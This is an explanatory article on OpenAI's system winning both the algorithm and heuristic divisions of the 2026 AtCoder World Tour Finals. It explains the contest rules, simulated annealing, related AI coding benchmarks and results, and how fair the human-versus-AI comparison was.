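# What OpenAI's AtCoder 2026 victory does and does not show about human programmers

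## The AtCoder finals and the 2026 result

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit. Each problem has a specification that states exactly what the program must do, including the form of the input and output and usually a limit on running time. Contestants submit their programs to an automatic judge, a server that runs each program on hidden inputs and reports whether it passes or, in some contests, its score. Nobody marks the code for readability, and its author will probably never open it again after the contest. The sport has an olympiad for school pupils (the International Olympiad in Informatics) and a world championship for university teams (the International Collegiate Programming Contest), but much of it takes place on websites that hold contests all year.

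AtCoder is a Japanese site of this kind. Once a year it brings its most successful contestants to Tokyo for the AtCoder World Tour Finals (AWTF). *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the finals as one of the most prestigious events in the sport. In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed against the human finalists there in two contests and finished first in both.

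### Two kinds of contest

The finals have an Algorithm Division and a Heuristic Division, with different finalists and different problems.

Problems in the Algorithm Division have exact answers. A program must compute the right answer for every hidden input within the time limit, and the hard part is usually making it fast enough. For example, a simple problem might give 200,000 numbers and ask how many pairs add up to a certain total. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion additions, which is too many for a limit of a second or two. Sorting the list first and then working inwards from both ends gives the same count in a few million steps. Both programs are only a few lines long, so the challenge is to notice the faster method and be sure it is correct. Problems at the finals have the same form, but some of the best competitors in the world may need hours to find the fast method, or may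 never find it.

The Heuristic Division has a single optimisation problem, and no contestant expects to find a perfect answer to it. AtCoder's page for one of its team events, *第三回マスターズ選手権 -決勝-* (the final of its third Masters Championship), describes the format as building a better solution to a problem whose optimal solution is hard to find. Planning a delivery round for a thousand addresses is the textbook example. There are far too many possible orders to check, so a program with a few seconds to run can only look for a good round. It might start from any round, try small changes and keep mostly those that shorten the trip. If one contestant's program finds rounds 3% shorter than another's, it scores higher. There is nearly always some improvement left to find, so contestants tend to stop only when time runs out.

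### The finalists

Twelve people qualify in each division based on their results in the previous calendar year, which was 2025 for these finals. AtCoder fills the algorithm places from its Grand Contests and the heuristic places from its Heuristic Contests. The top 30 finishers in each contest earn points on a scale called GP30, which gives 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 26 for tenth and 1 for thirtieth. Short heuristic contests count for half as much as long ones. One heuristic contest, AHC 058, had 804 human participants, according to Sakana AI, a company that entered its own agent.

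AtCoder invites the twelve contestants with the highest totals in each division and pays for their flights and hotels. Finalists can't take part remotely, so if one can't travel, the place goes to the next person in the ranking.

That seems to have happened three times in 2026. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) omits the people ranked 5th and 12th and includes those ranked 13th and 14th. The last of them, peti1234 of Hungary, qualified with 89 points, fewer than a single contest win is worth. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) runs from rank 2 to rank 13, so the top heuristic qualifier of 2025 was missing. That list also omits Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer known as Psyho, who won the 2025 heuristic final narrowly ahead of an OpenAI model. The human finalists in each division were therefore very nearly the year's best twelve by AtCoder's measure.

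Eleven of the heuristic finalists came from Japan and one from Georgia. Of the algorithm finalists, five came from China, two from Japan, and the rest from Belarus, Canada, Hungary, the United States and one country AtCoder lists only as "other".

### The rules in 2026

AtCoder advertised a "Human vs. AI" exhibition match in both divisions. In such a match, the machine's result is compared with the humans' results, but the humans compete only with one another for the prizes. OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, supplied a model and a small harness, which is software that runs the model repeatedly or in parallel, executes its code and selects what to submit. The harness lets the system use more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training.

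First prize in each division was 1,000,000 yen, with 300,000 for second and 100,000 for third. AtCoder also offered a 600,000 yen "Humanity Prevails Award" in each division for a participant who came first and beat the AI.

The heuristic contest ran over two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants could resubmit without penalty but had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. The previous year's final was shorter, with ten hours for one problem, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025).

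The ranking shown during the 2026 heuristic contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each contestant's last working submission on a larger set of new inputs, which removed most of the benefit of tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional ranking. The last working submission counted even if an earlier one was better.

The algorithm contest gave contestants seven hours to solve five problems, and they could submit solutions for judging at any point. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists the same 420-minute limit for the parallel public contest, which had the same point values. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists those values as 900 each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. The choice of problem matters because someone who solves only D, for 2,500 points, ranks above someone who solves both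 A and C, for 2,400.

Time and mistakes count only when contestants have the same score, in which case the one with the lower penalty ranks higher. The penalty is the time a contestant took to reach that score, plus five minutes for each incorrect attempt. Suppose two contestants each have 1,800 points from A and B. One took 150 minutes and made four incorrect attempts, for a penalty of 170 minutes. The other took 165 minutes with no incorrect attempts, and so ranks higher.

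### The outcome

The heuristic contest ended on the night of Wednesday 8 July 2026, with OpenAI's system in first place ahead of all twelve finalists. Understanding AI said the margin was hard to quantify. One reason is that a heuristic score is specific to its problem, and the maximum possible score is unknown.

The algorithm contest followed on Thursday 9 July. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, and no human solved problem C or E.

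The maximum score is 900 + 900 + 1,500 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 8,300, so the system had a perfect score. The runner-up could have reached their total only by solving both 900-point problems and one 2,500-point problem. Since no human solved E, tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

| Problem | Points | Unusually hard, in Dębiak's view | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | | Solved | Solved |
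| B | 900 | | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | | Solved | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Yes | Solved | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Yes | Solved | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | | 8,300 | 4,300 |

tour1st solved every problem that any human solved, so the twelve finalists' pooled accepted solutions would still have scored 4,300 points. The system couldn't have won on the lower-scoring problems alone. A, B and C total 3,300 points, which would have left it behind tour1st. It needed at least one of D and E to finish first. It solved both and finished 4,000 points ahead, so the penalty rule didn't affect the result.

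According to The Decoder, Dębiak, who followed the contest on X, described problems D and E as unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. At least one person solved D, but no human solved E or C, even though C was worth 1,000 points less than D. One plausible reason is time, since a contestant who spends hours on D for 2,500 points has less left for C. C may also have been harder than its point value suggested. The final scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

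Readers may also confuse the runner-up, tour1st, with the far better-known "tourist". The runner-up, whose handle has a numeral 1, is a Chinese finalist who scored the 4,300 points and was the highest-placed human, after qualifying joint eighth, in the lower half of the field. The handle "tourist", spelt with an i, belongs to Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, the favourite, who had qualified first and was also competing. Korotkevich's AtCoder rating, which rises with good results, was 3797, against 3381 for tour1st. In the pre-contest questionnaire that AtCoder published, tour1st named Korotkevich as a competitive programmer to respect and gave "Reach Top 11" as an aspiration for the finals, a modest target in a field of twelve.

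Nobody met the conditions for the Humanity Prevails Award in either division. At the award ceremony, the organisers instead gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards for its results in the two contests. According to Understanding AI, the company's models had not been good enough to enter the algorithm contest a year earlier.

The same newsletter article that described the humans as crushed also said, directly under its headline, that human programmers were not obsolete yet. Both statements can be true if the finals test only part of what programmers do, and they appear to. Each contest gave the contestants a complete specification and scored their answers automatically. Professional programmers often have to work out what the specification should be, and then maintain the code for years. What OpenAI's two wins in Tokyo show about human programmers depends on three open questions: how much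 carry-over there is (the degree to which skill on one kind of task predicts skill on another), whether the two sides competed on comparable terms, and what "obsolete" means.

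## What solving all five algorithm problems shows

The Algorithm Division mainly tests whether someone can find a mathematical idea that makes an exact computation fast enough. According to The Decoder, Dębiak described AtCoder's onsite algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking but relatively easy to implement. To solve the five problems, OpenAI's system had to invent such ideas or recognise where known ones applied. The difference matters because far more people can apply a known method than invent a new one.

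### How an idea makes a program fast

Suppose a problem is to count how many unbroken stretches of a list of whole numbers, some of them negative, add up to zero. The list 3, −1, 1, −3, 2, 4 has 21 stretches, counting single numbers and the whole list. Three add up to zero: "3, −1, 1, −3", "−1, 1" and "1, −3, 2".

The slowest program adds up each stretch from scratch. A faster one extends the stretch from each starting point one number at a time, so each new stretch takes only one addition. The fastest keeps a running total, which for this list goes 0, 3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 6. Whenever the total returns to an earlier value, the numbers in between add up to zero, so the program can count repeated values instead of checking every stretch. Here 0, 3 and 2 each appear twice, which gives the three stretches.

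For each number, this program does one addition and one look-up to find how often it has already reached the same total. The table compares the methods on a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

| Method | Steps for 6 numbers | Steps for 1,000,000 numbers | Time for 1,000,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up every stretch from scratch | 56 | 170 million billion | About 5 years |
| Extend each stretch one number at a time | 21 | 500 billion | About 8 minutes |
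| Count repeated running totals | 12 | 2 million | 0.002 seconds |

All three methods give the right answer, but only the last finishes within the two-second limit. The fast program is about ten lines long. Anyone who has seen the running-total trick can write it in a few minutes, but someone who hasn't has to invent the trick first.

Real contest problems often need more than one such step. The official solutions for the International Collegiate Programming Contest's Asia Pacific Championship (ICPC, 2026) include an example. A program has to sort a set of strings, but can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Placing each new string by repeatedly halving the list of possible positions takes up to ten comparisons per string, or about 9,000 for 1,000 strings. The official solution takes advantage of the alphabet having only 26 letters. It uses five comparisons to find the right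 part of the order and a sixth to check it. The program searches the whole list only when the check fails, which can happen at most 25 times, so the total is about 6,250 comparisons.

Problems at the AtCoder finals can be much harder. In AtCoder's questionnaire, Korotkevich named "Adjacent Xor Game", from an earlier final, as the most challenging problem he had ever solved. He hoped to update that answer in 2026.

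### The seven hours

The 2026 problems seem to have been harder than the previous year's. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) lists five problems worth 800 to 2,000 points each, with a 300-minute limit. The same problem writer, maroonrk, set the 2026 contest, where the two hardest problems were worth 2,500 points each and contestants had two more hours. Point values are only a rough guide, since they reflect how hard the organisers expect a problem to be.

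OpenAI's system solved A, B and C quickly. The Decoder compares this pace with the company's tests on earlier competitions, where the system had typically solved every problem in under an hour. But two hours into this contest, several attempts at D and E had failed. No human had solved more than one problem by then.

The system solved D after about three hours, bringing its score to 5,800 points with about four hours left. That was already 1,500 points more than any human's final score, so solving E later completed the perfect score but didn't affect who came first.

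Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, appeared on the contest livestream while E was still unsolved. Minaiev had expected the system to solve everything, but found the way the contest went "pretty unexpected" because D and E were much harder than the earlier AtCoder problems the team knew. Minaiev also said that six months earlier OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the five.

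Minaiev had an obvious interest in stressing the difficulty, since it made the achievement look greater. But Dębiak viewed the two problems much the same way, and the human results also suggest that E, at least, was difficult.

Dębiak also observed during the contest that the AI had moved past the stage where it either found a correct solution quickly or was completely helpless. One would expect that earlier pattern from a system that mostly recognises familiar problems, because more time doesn't help it with a type it doesn't recognise. Solving D after hours of failed attempts looks more like working a problem out.

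A late success doesn't prove that the system learned from its mistakes, because many separate tries could also produce one. Suppose each new attempt has a 1% chance of being right, whatever the system tried before. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 95%. Even if the system succeeded this way, some attempt had to contain the right idea, and no human's attempt at problem E did.

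### Memory, practice and the judge

A common objection to AI results on tests is that the model may have memorised the answers. Language models learn from text that can include old contest problems and their solutions. A model that has seen a problem may reproduce its solution without being able to solve similar problems.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for the Tokyo result. The problems were new, and the system could not search the internet for related ones. It also probably would not have needed three hours for problem D if it had learned the solutions in advance.

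A better objection is that the new problems were of familiar types. Contest problems draw on a shared stock of techniques, and the running-total trick is one of the simplest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much practice with such problems helps. The Nvidia team started with a small model that solved 16.9% of the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems when it had one attempt at each. They trained it on 1.2 million examples of another model reasoning through contest problems, after removing the test problems. The small model then solved 47.3%.

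Practice on old contest problems can nearly triple a model's success on ones it has never seen. OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train its systems specifically for each of the competitions it entered before 2026, but general training may include plenty of similar material. The human finalists have also spent years practising on old problems, and nobody concludes that they can't solve new ones. But for both humans and machines, this practice limits what success on contest problems can show about unfamiliar kinds of work.

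Wide knowledge may have helped the system on problem C. The system solved C early and no human solved it, whereas D took the system hours and at least one human solved it. Perhaps C depended on a well-documented technique that few of the finalists knew, though the humans could also have run short of time.

Another reason for doubt is that contestants learn from the judge when an attempt is wrong. Someone designing a new method at work may have no such check and may not discover a mistake until much later.

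Ficek and colleagues' experiments suggest that the value of this feedback depends on how detailed it is. Their method submits a batch of programs, uses the results to guide new attempts, and repeats this for up to five rounds. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) awards partial scores, so a contestant learns which parts of a problem a program handles correctly. On the 2025 IOI problems, the team's larger model averaged 343.9 points out of 600 after one round and 502.0 after five. The ICPC gives no partial scores, and on its 2025 problems the same model went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to 9.6, then stopped improving. Part of each gain must have come simply from making more attempts.

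In the AtCoder finals, as in ICPC, a program earns all of a problem's points or none. Feedback from the judge therefore probably helped OpenAI's system modestly overall, though it may have mattered more on problems D and E, where early attempts failed. The human finalists had the same judge, so its feedback can't explain why they did worse.

### Results at other contests

In 2025 there was still good reason to doubt that AI could do well on problems like these. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from ICPC, the IOI and the contest site Codeforces. Olympiad medallists sorted the problems by type and went through the models' failed programs line by line. With one attempt per problem and no external tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones.

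The medallists found that models did well when the main difficulty was writing a long or intricate program, but badly when a problem needed subtle reasoning or had many separate cases. The models often gave confident justifications for wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that most of the high scores others had reported came from precise implementation and tool use rather than superior reasoning.

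By that account, the AtCoder finals should have been especially hard for AI, since the problems need a lot of thought and relatively little code. The perfect score shows that the conclusion no longer holds for the best systems. Models that anyone can download have also improved greatly. Ficek and colleagues ran one of them, GLM-5.2, on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and it solved 83.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. That figure covers the whole benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 result on hard problems.

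OpenAI had also done well before Tokyo. Its system placed around the middle of the field at the 2024 IOI and narrowly missed a bronze medal. In 2025 it ranked sixth against 330 human contestants.

The ICPC World Finals followed later that year. Human teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. No human team solved all 12, but OpenAI's system did, which would have put it first. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last.

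Competitive programmers discussed the ICPC result under a post by jonathanirvings on Codeforces. One suspected that the AI might have used the judge to extract information about the hidden inputs. Another replied that OpenAI had solved 11 of the problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions only for the last, which makes it unlikely that the answers came from the judge. Others questioned whether OpenAI had worked under looser conditions than the teams, or suggested that ICPC problems might be "AI-friendly". The Tokyo result makes the last explanation less convincing, because AtCoder's problems differ in character and the system still solved them all.

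A month after Tokyo, Nvidia's system beat the top human score at the IOI. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China came first among nearly 400 contestants, with 498.27 points. Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the same problems. Ficek and colleagues ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time limit and maximum of 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. The run was unofficial, and the olympiad's organisers didn't supervise it.

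The researchers say they started with a large general model and trained it further on contest problems. In each of the first four rounds, the system generated 200 programs for each problem. It grouped similar programs and submitted one from each of ten groups, so that the ten were as different as possible. It then used the partial scores to guide the next round.

For the last round, the system generated 1,000 programs per problem. The model also wrote test inputs and a script to rank the programs by how they performed, and the system submitted the top ten. Altogether, it could generate 1,800 programs per problem and submit 50.

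The team also compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They evidently thought the extra attempts were worth the loss of accuracy. The resulting score measures the whole system, including as many as 760 Nvidia processors, and the model would have done much worse with a single attempt at each problem.

The win doesn't seem to have been a fluke. Five later runs with a simpler version of the method averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have put the system just behind Xu. IOI contestants are school pupils, so the human opposition was weaker than in Tokyo. Still, a second company had beaten every human at a major algorithm contest. The researchers plan to release the model publicly.

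### Problems nobody had solved

Contestants have another advantage over researchers because they know a solution exists. If a problem allows a million numbers as input and two seconds of running time, its author must have a method fast enough to meet that limit, so contestants can immediately abandon any slower approach. Researchers looking for a faster algorithm often don't know whether one exists.

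In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems, as Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. One result is a faster way to multiply large whole numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two numbers with n digits, or a trillion steps for numbers with a million digits. The best earlier algorithms took about n log n steps, or roughly 20 million for the same numbers, ignoring constant factors, which can be large in practice.

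Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, gives the new bound as n times log n raised to a power about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ less than 1. For numbers with a billion digits, the difference between this and n log n is far less than a single step, so the algorithm has no practical use. The AI's improvement matters for theory. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

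The result makes it harder to argue that AI can only find fast methods when a problem's author already has one. But it came from an unreleased model three months after the finals, so it doesn't show that the system in Tokyo could have done the same. Success was also much less reliable than in contests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch, the papers contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them, about one in eleven.

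The October papers also included a tiny improvement for the Fourier transform, as Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. The transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies, and engineers use it constantly. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n measurements.

In November OpenAI proved a far stronger result, which Andreas Maier (2026) discussed in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. In a standard mathematical model, where each step combines two earlier values using fixed multipliers, the transform needs only about n√(log n) steps. For a million measurements, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, again ignoring constant factors. OpenAI also proved that no method in this model can do substantially better, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified the argument. AtCoder contestants don't have to prove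 such results. They only need to write a program that finishes within the time limit.

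## What winning the optimisation contest shows

Heuristic optimisation is the search for good solutions when finding the best one is impractical. The work is arguably long, creative and open-ended, and many people expect humans to keep their edge over AI longest in work of that kind.

In a heuristic contest, a submitted program typically spends a few seconds searching for a good solution to each input, while the contestant, human or AI, spends hours searching for a better program.

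### How simulated annealing works

One of the most widely used methods is simulated annealing, whose name comes from the slow cooling that makes metal less brittle. The program starts with any valid solution and repeats these steps, often millions of times:

1. Make a small random change to the current solution.
2. If the change helps, keep it.
3. If the change makes things worse, sometimes keep it anyway. The greater the loss, the lower the chance.
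4. Become slightly stricter about accepting losses, and start again.

The third step helps because a change that lengthens a route can lead to a shorter one. Suppose a delivery van has a 100 km round that crosses a river in the morning to reach two houses, and again in the afternoon to reach two more. Visiting all four in the morning would be shorter, but the program moves only one visit at a time. Moving the first afternoon visit to the morning lengthens the round to 102 km, because the van still has to cross in the afternoon for the other house. Moving the second visit as well cuts the round to 90 km.

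A program that keeps only improvements will never make the first move, so it stays at 100 km. Programmers call this dead end a local optimum. Simulated annealing can escape it by temporarily accepting a worse result.

The usual rule is to accept a loss with probability exp(−loss/temperature). Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the temperature is a setting that the program lowers as it runs. Suppose the temperature is 4 when the program tries moving the first house. The loss is 2 km, so the probability is exp(−2/4), or about 0.61. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the change if the number is below 0.61. If it draws 0.42, it accepts the 102 km round, and the 90 km round is then one move away. Later, at a temperature of 1, the probability would be about 0.14, so the program would reject the change on the same draw.

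| Temperature | Chance of accepting a 0.5 km loss | A 2 km loss | An 8 km loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (early) | 88% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 (later) | 61% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 (near the end) | 14% | 0.03% | Practically zero |

Two contestants who both use simulated annealing can get very different results. The results depend largely on which changes the program tries and how quickly it can calculate their effects, since a faster program can test more changes before time runs out. In AtCoder's questionnaire for the 2026 finalists, bowwowforeach of Japan named "simulated annealing speed-up battles" as a favourite type of problem.

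Other problems depend more on finding the right starting point. Shun_PI, also of Japan, found problems hardest when a contestant can't begin without "a genius greedy approach". A greedy method builds a solution piece by piece, always taking whatever looks best at that moment. In 2025 there was some reason to think AI was better at speeding up and tuning known methods than at finding an unusual starting point.

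### The narrow human win in 2025

The problem in the 2025 heuristic final was "Group Commands and Wall Planning", and AtCoder gave each submitted program two seconds to run. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), OpenAI entered a model comparable to o3, its reasoning model at the time. The model worked for the full ten hours without human help.

The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead, and then caught up. Dębiak overtook it near the end, but the model had led for most of the contest, according to Understanding AI.

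Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model 1,654,675,725,406. That is a margin of about 9.5%. The model beat every other human finalist, including terry_u16, the human runner-up, who returned for the 2026 final. Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, had slept for about ten hours in three days and felt "barely alive", according to PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee*.

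The organiser said afterwards that the AI had fallen short in creativity, while OpenAI valued the contest as a test of long-term planning and improvement through trial and error. These views are compatible, because a contestant can lead for hours by steadily improving a good approach and then lose to someone who finds a better one.

Still, Dębiak's win on a single problem was weak evidence that AI lacked creativity in general. The other human finalists lost to him by even more than the AI did, and nobody concluded that humans lacked creativity.

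### A wider test

*ALE-Bench*, a benchmark by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues at Sakana AI, the University of Tokyo and AtCoder, covers many more problems. It collects 40 from AtCoder's past heuristic contests, including routing, scheduling, packing and network design. In one, the program receives a large set of delivery requests and has two seconds to choose a fixed number of them and plan the shortest route it can, collecting each item before dropping it off.

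The benchmark reproduces the original contest conditions, so researchers can see where an AI's program would have ranked among the human contestants. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* explains that the company wanted such a test because AI was close to the maximum score on many coding tests with right or wrong answers, and those tests measured creativity, persistence and learning from trial and error poorly.

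The 2025 results showed how much performance depends on the harness. Imajuku and colleagues compared three ways of using one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by their performance on AtCoder's scale, where higher is better.

| Harness | Average performance | Equivalent human rank | Model cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general software agent | 903 | Top 82.8% | $3.25 |
| Repeated revision of the model's own program | 1,198 | Top 54.1% | $11.10 |
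| ALE-Agent, built for these contests | 1,879 | Top 6.8% | $100.33 |

ALE-Agent gave the model expert advice on standard techniques, including simulated annealing. It also kept many candidate programs and worked mostly on the promising ones. The model alone was a middling contestant at best, but with this help it was a strong one. Part of the gain must have come from higher spending, which was about nine times what repeated revision cost.

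Imajuku and colleagues also found that language models were particularly good at implementing simulated annealing. This fits the organiser's verdict on the 2025 final, since annealing is a known method and much of the work is in implementing it well.

### Sakana AI's win

On 14 December 2025, a later version of ALE-Agent came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The people who set the problem hadn't expected this. Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on the attempt, and the agent made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google.

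The problem was to plan production in a factory that makes apples. Some machines make apples, others make those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. A program had to decide what to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps.

A simpler version shows the difficulty. Suppose that at each step one machine makes an apple, while another makes a new apple machine that starts producing one step later. With ten steps left, the first will produce 10 apples and the second will lead to 45. With two steps left, the first will produce 2 and the second will lead to 1. A greedy program that always buys whatever produces the most apples immediately will never buy the second machine, so it will miss most of the possible output.

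ALE-Agent's greedy method dealt with this by treating machines that weren't yet working as if they already had value, an idea the agent called "virtual power". The agent used this method to build a first plan, then improved it with simulated annealing.

The setters had expected contestants to explore several broad investment plans first and use annealing only to refine the best ones. Small changes can't easily turn one broad plan into another. ALE-Agent instead used annealing to make large changes, rebuilding much of the plan at once. Sakana AI found in its analysis that these large changes contributed significantly to the score.

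Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests and is one of the researchers behind ALE-Bench, said the solution went beyond what the problem's author expected. Earlier versions of the agent had usually chosen expected methods and earned their rankings by implementing them well. But Iwata noted that the human runner-up, yosupo, also used large changes to the plan. So at least one person reached the same main idea in the same four hours, and ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have come from the variety of ways it rebuilt the plan.

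Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly because a good greedy method seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, Nochide still thought humans had done better on the greedy part, and attributed the agent's advantage to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning.

Making many attempts isn't enough by itself, and what a system learns from the failed ones evidently matters a great deal. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* (2026), a page on a site that tracks AI results, lists later attempts at the same problem with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The best of 25,600 programs from this model scored about 772 million points, well below the fifth-best human's 845 million. TTT-Discover, a method that continues to train the model while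 it works on a problem, scored 848.4 million with the same model, slightly more than ALE-Agent had scored in the contest.

Despite its win, ALE-Agent's overall record was weaker than those of the best humans. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 from all of ALE-Agent's contests, which would have placed it 66th among active contestants. The human finalists in Tokyo the following July had ratings from 2904 to 3332. Sakana AI also said its agents still had to master tasks lasting several days.

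### How far ahead was OpenAI in 2026?

For the 2026 final, the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans, according to Understanding AI. Past contests suggest that one way to do this is to choose a problem where fast, well-tuned annealing makes no progress without an unusual idea. However, Nochide's experience shows that even an expert author can misjudge what will be difficult for AI.

Posts on X gave OpenAI's winning system about 50 billion points, roughly four times the best human score. These figures are unofficial, and scores posted during the contest could change in the final tests on new inputs. Even if the figures are right, they don't mean the system was four times as good as the best human contestant.

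Consider two programs that plan delivery rounds for the same addresses, where the shortest conceivable round is 200 km. One finds a round of 208 km and the other a round of 202 km. The organisers could score them in many ways, including these two:

| Round | Score if points = 1,000,000 ÷ km | Score if points = 1,000 ÷ (km − 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 208 km | 4,808 | 125 |
| 202 km | 4,950 | 500 |
| Ratio of scores | 1.03 | 4 |

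One round is about 3% shorter than the other under both rules, but the difference looks trivial under the first rule and overwhelming under the second. A fourfold lead might therefore reflect a much better method or a small improvement that the scoring rule magnified.

In Sakana AI's contest, the five best humans and the agent all scored within 0.4% of one another, although several hundred other people had entered. That narrow gap doesn't show that they were far more evenly matched than Dębiak and OpenAI's model were in 2025, when the margin was 9.5%.

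Comparing the AI's lead with the gaps between humans is more informative. According to Wizwand, ALE-Agent beat the best human by about 699,000 points, slightly less than the 736,000-point gap between the top two humans. By that measure, it won by an ordinary margin. The same comparison for 2026 would show whether OpenAI's lead was far outside the normal spread among finalists.

Dębiak expressed the lead in time instead. He told Understanding AI that he guessed humans would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score. This is easier to interpret than a ratio because it doesn't depend directly on the scoring rule. It also implies a very large lead, since the contest lasted only two days.

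But Dębiak stressed that the number was hard to predict. If the AI's lead came from hundreds of small improvements, a human might need days to reproduce them. If it came mostly from one idea, someone might close the gap within an afternoon of thinking of it, or work for weeks and never think of it. Dębiak wasn't a 2026 finalist, so he made the estimate as an expert who hadn't spent the two days competing on the problem. His estimate is still the best available indication of the gap, and the AI's win would have been clear even if the gap had been much smaller.

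### Long, creative and open-ended work

The win badly weakens the claim that humans keep an edge in tasks simply because they are long, at least for tasks of up to two days. In 2025 a human overtook OpenAI's model late in a ten-hour contest, but a year later the humans had two days and still couldn't catch the system.

The heuristic contestants, like the algorithm finalists, could quickly find out how well each attempt had done. Trying thousands of alternatives quickly would help much less on a project where nobody can tell for weeks whether a decision was right.

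The evidence on creativity is less clear. OpenAI's system won on a problem that the organisers had chosen to suit humans, so whatever it lacked in 2025 no longer stopped it from winning. But the score doesn't show whether it won with an original idea, a great deal of tuning, or both. Experts did examine Sakana AI's winning program, which seems to have involved both. The agent found an approach that the setters hadn't foreseen, but it did so through extensive trial and error, and a human had a similar idea.

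The distinction between human-like inspiration and wide search may also not matter much in a contest. People find many of their best ideas by trying things that don't work, and they don't lose points for it. If AI can reliably produce better solutions than the best humans by searching more widely, the humans still lose, even if the AI lacks such inspiration. The distinction matters more when attempts are expensive or slow, because a contestant who needs fewer attempts then has an advantage.

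Only the solutions were open-ended. AtCoder had fixed the scoring before the contest started, so anyone could tell which of two programs was better by running them.

Some valuable work has this form. Imajuku and colleagues chose AtCoder's problems partly because they resemble industrial ones, and Nochide works for ALGO ARTIS, a company that specialises in optimisation. OpenAI's win is fairly direct evidence that, once someone has written a good scoring rule, AI can compete with people who do such work.

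Writing that rule can be a large part of the job. The shortest delivery round might give one driver a 14-hour day, or bring frozen food to a shop before it opens. A program that minimises distance will still choose that round unless someone adds a penalty for those problems. Neither the finalists in Tokyo nor the AI had to make that kind of decision.

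## How fair the match was

OpenAI's system beat the finalists under AtCoder's rules, but those rules made only some of the conditions equal. "Better than humans" can mean better in the same amount of time, at the same cost, with the same computing power, or as one system against one person, and the match didn't test all four.

| Sense of "better than humans" | What the match showed |
|---|---|
| Within the same hours | Yes in the algorithm contest, and very probably in the heuristic contest |
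| At the same cost | Unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published the cost |
| With the same computing power | Not tested |
| As one system against one person | Yes, if many copies of a model count as one system and no human helped it |

### Hours, cost and computing power

Both sides had the same seven hours for the algorithm problems. It is less clear whether they had equal working time in the heuristic contest, because it included a night. AtCoder took no submissions for ten hours, but the rule doesn't cover work on the program itself. In AtCoder's questionnaire, the heuristic finalists who answered said they usually sleep six to ten hours. A machine could have kept working, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its system did.

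The overnight hours probably didn't decide the contest. Dębiak estimated for Understanding AI that the system's lead was worth at least a few days of human work, which is much longer than one night. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that lead the system built while the finalists slept.

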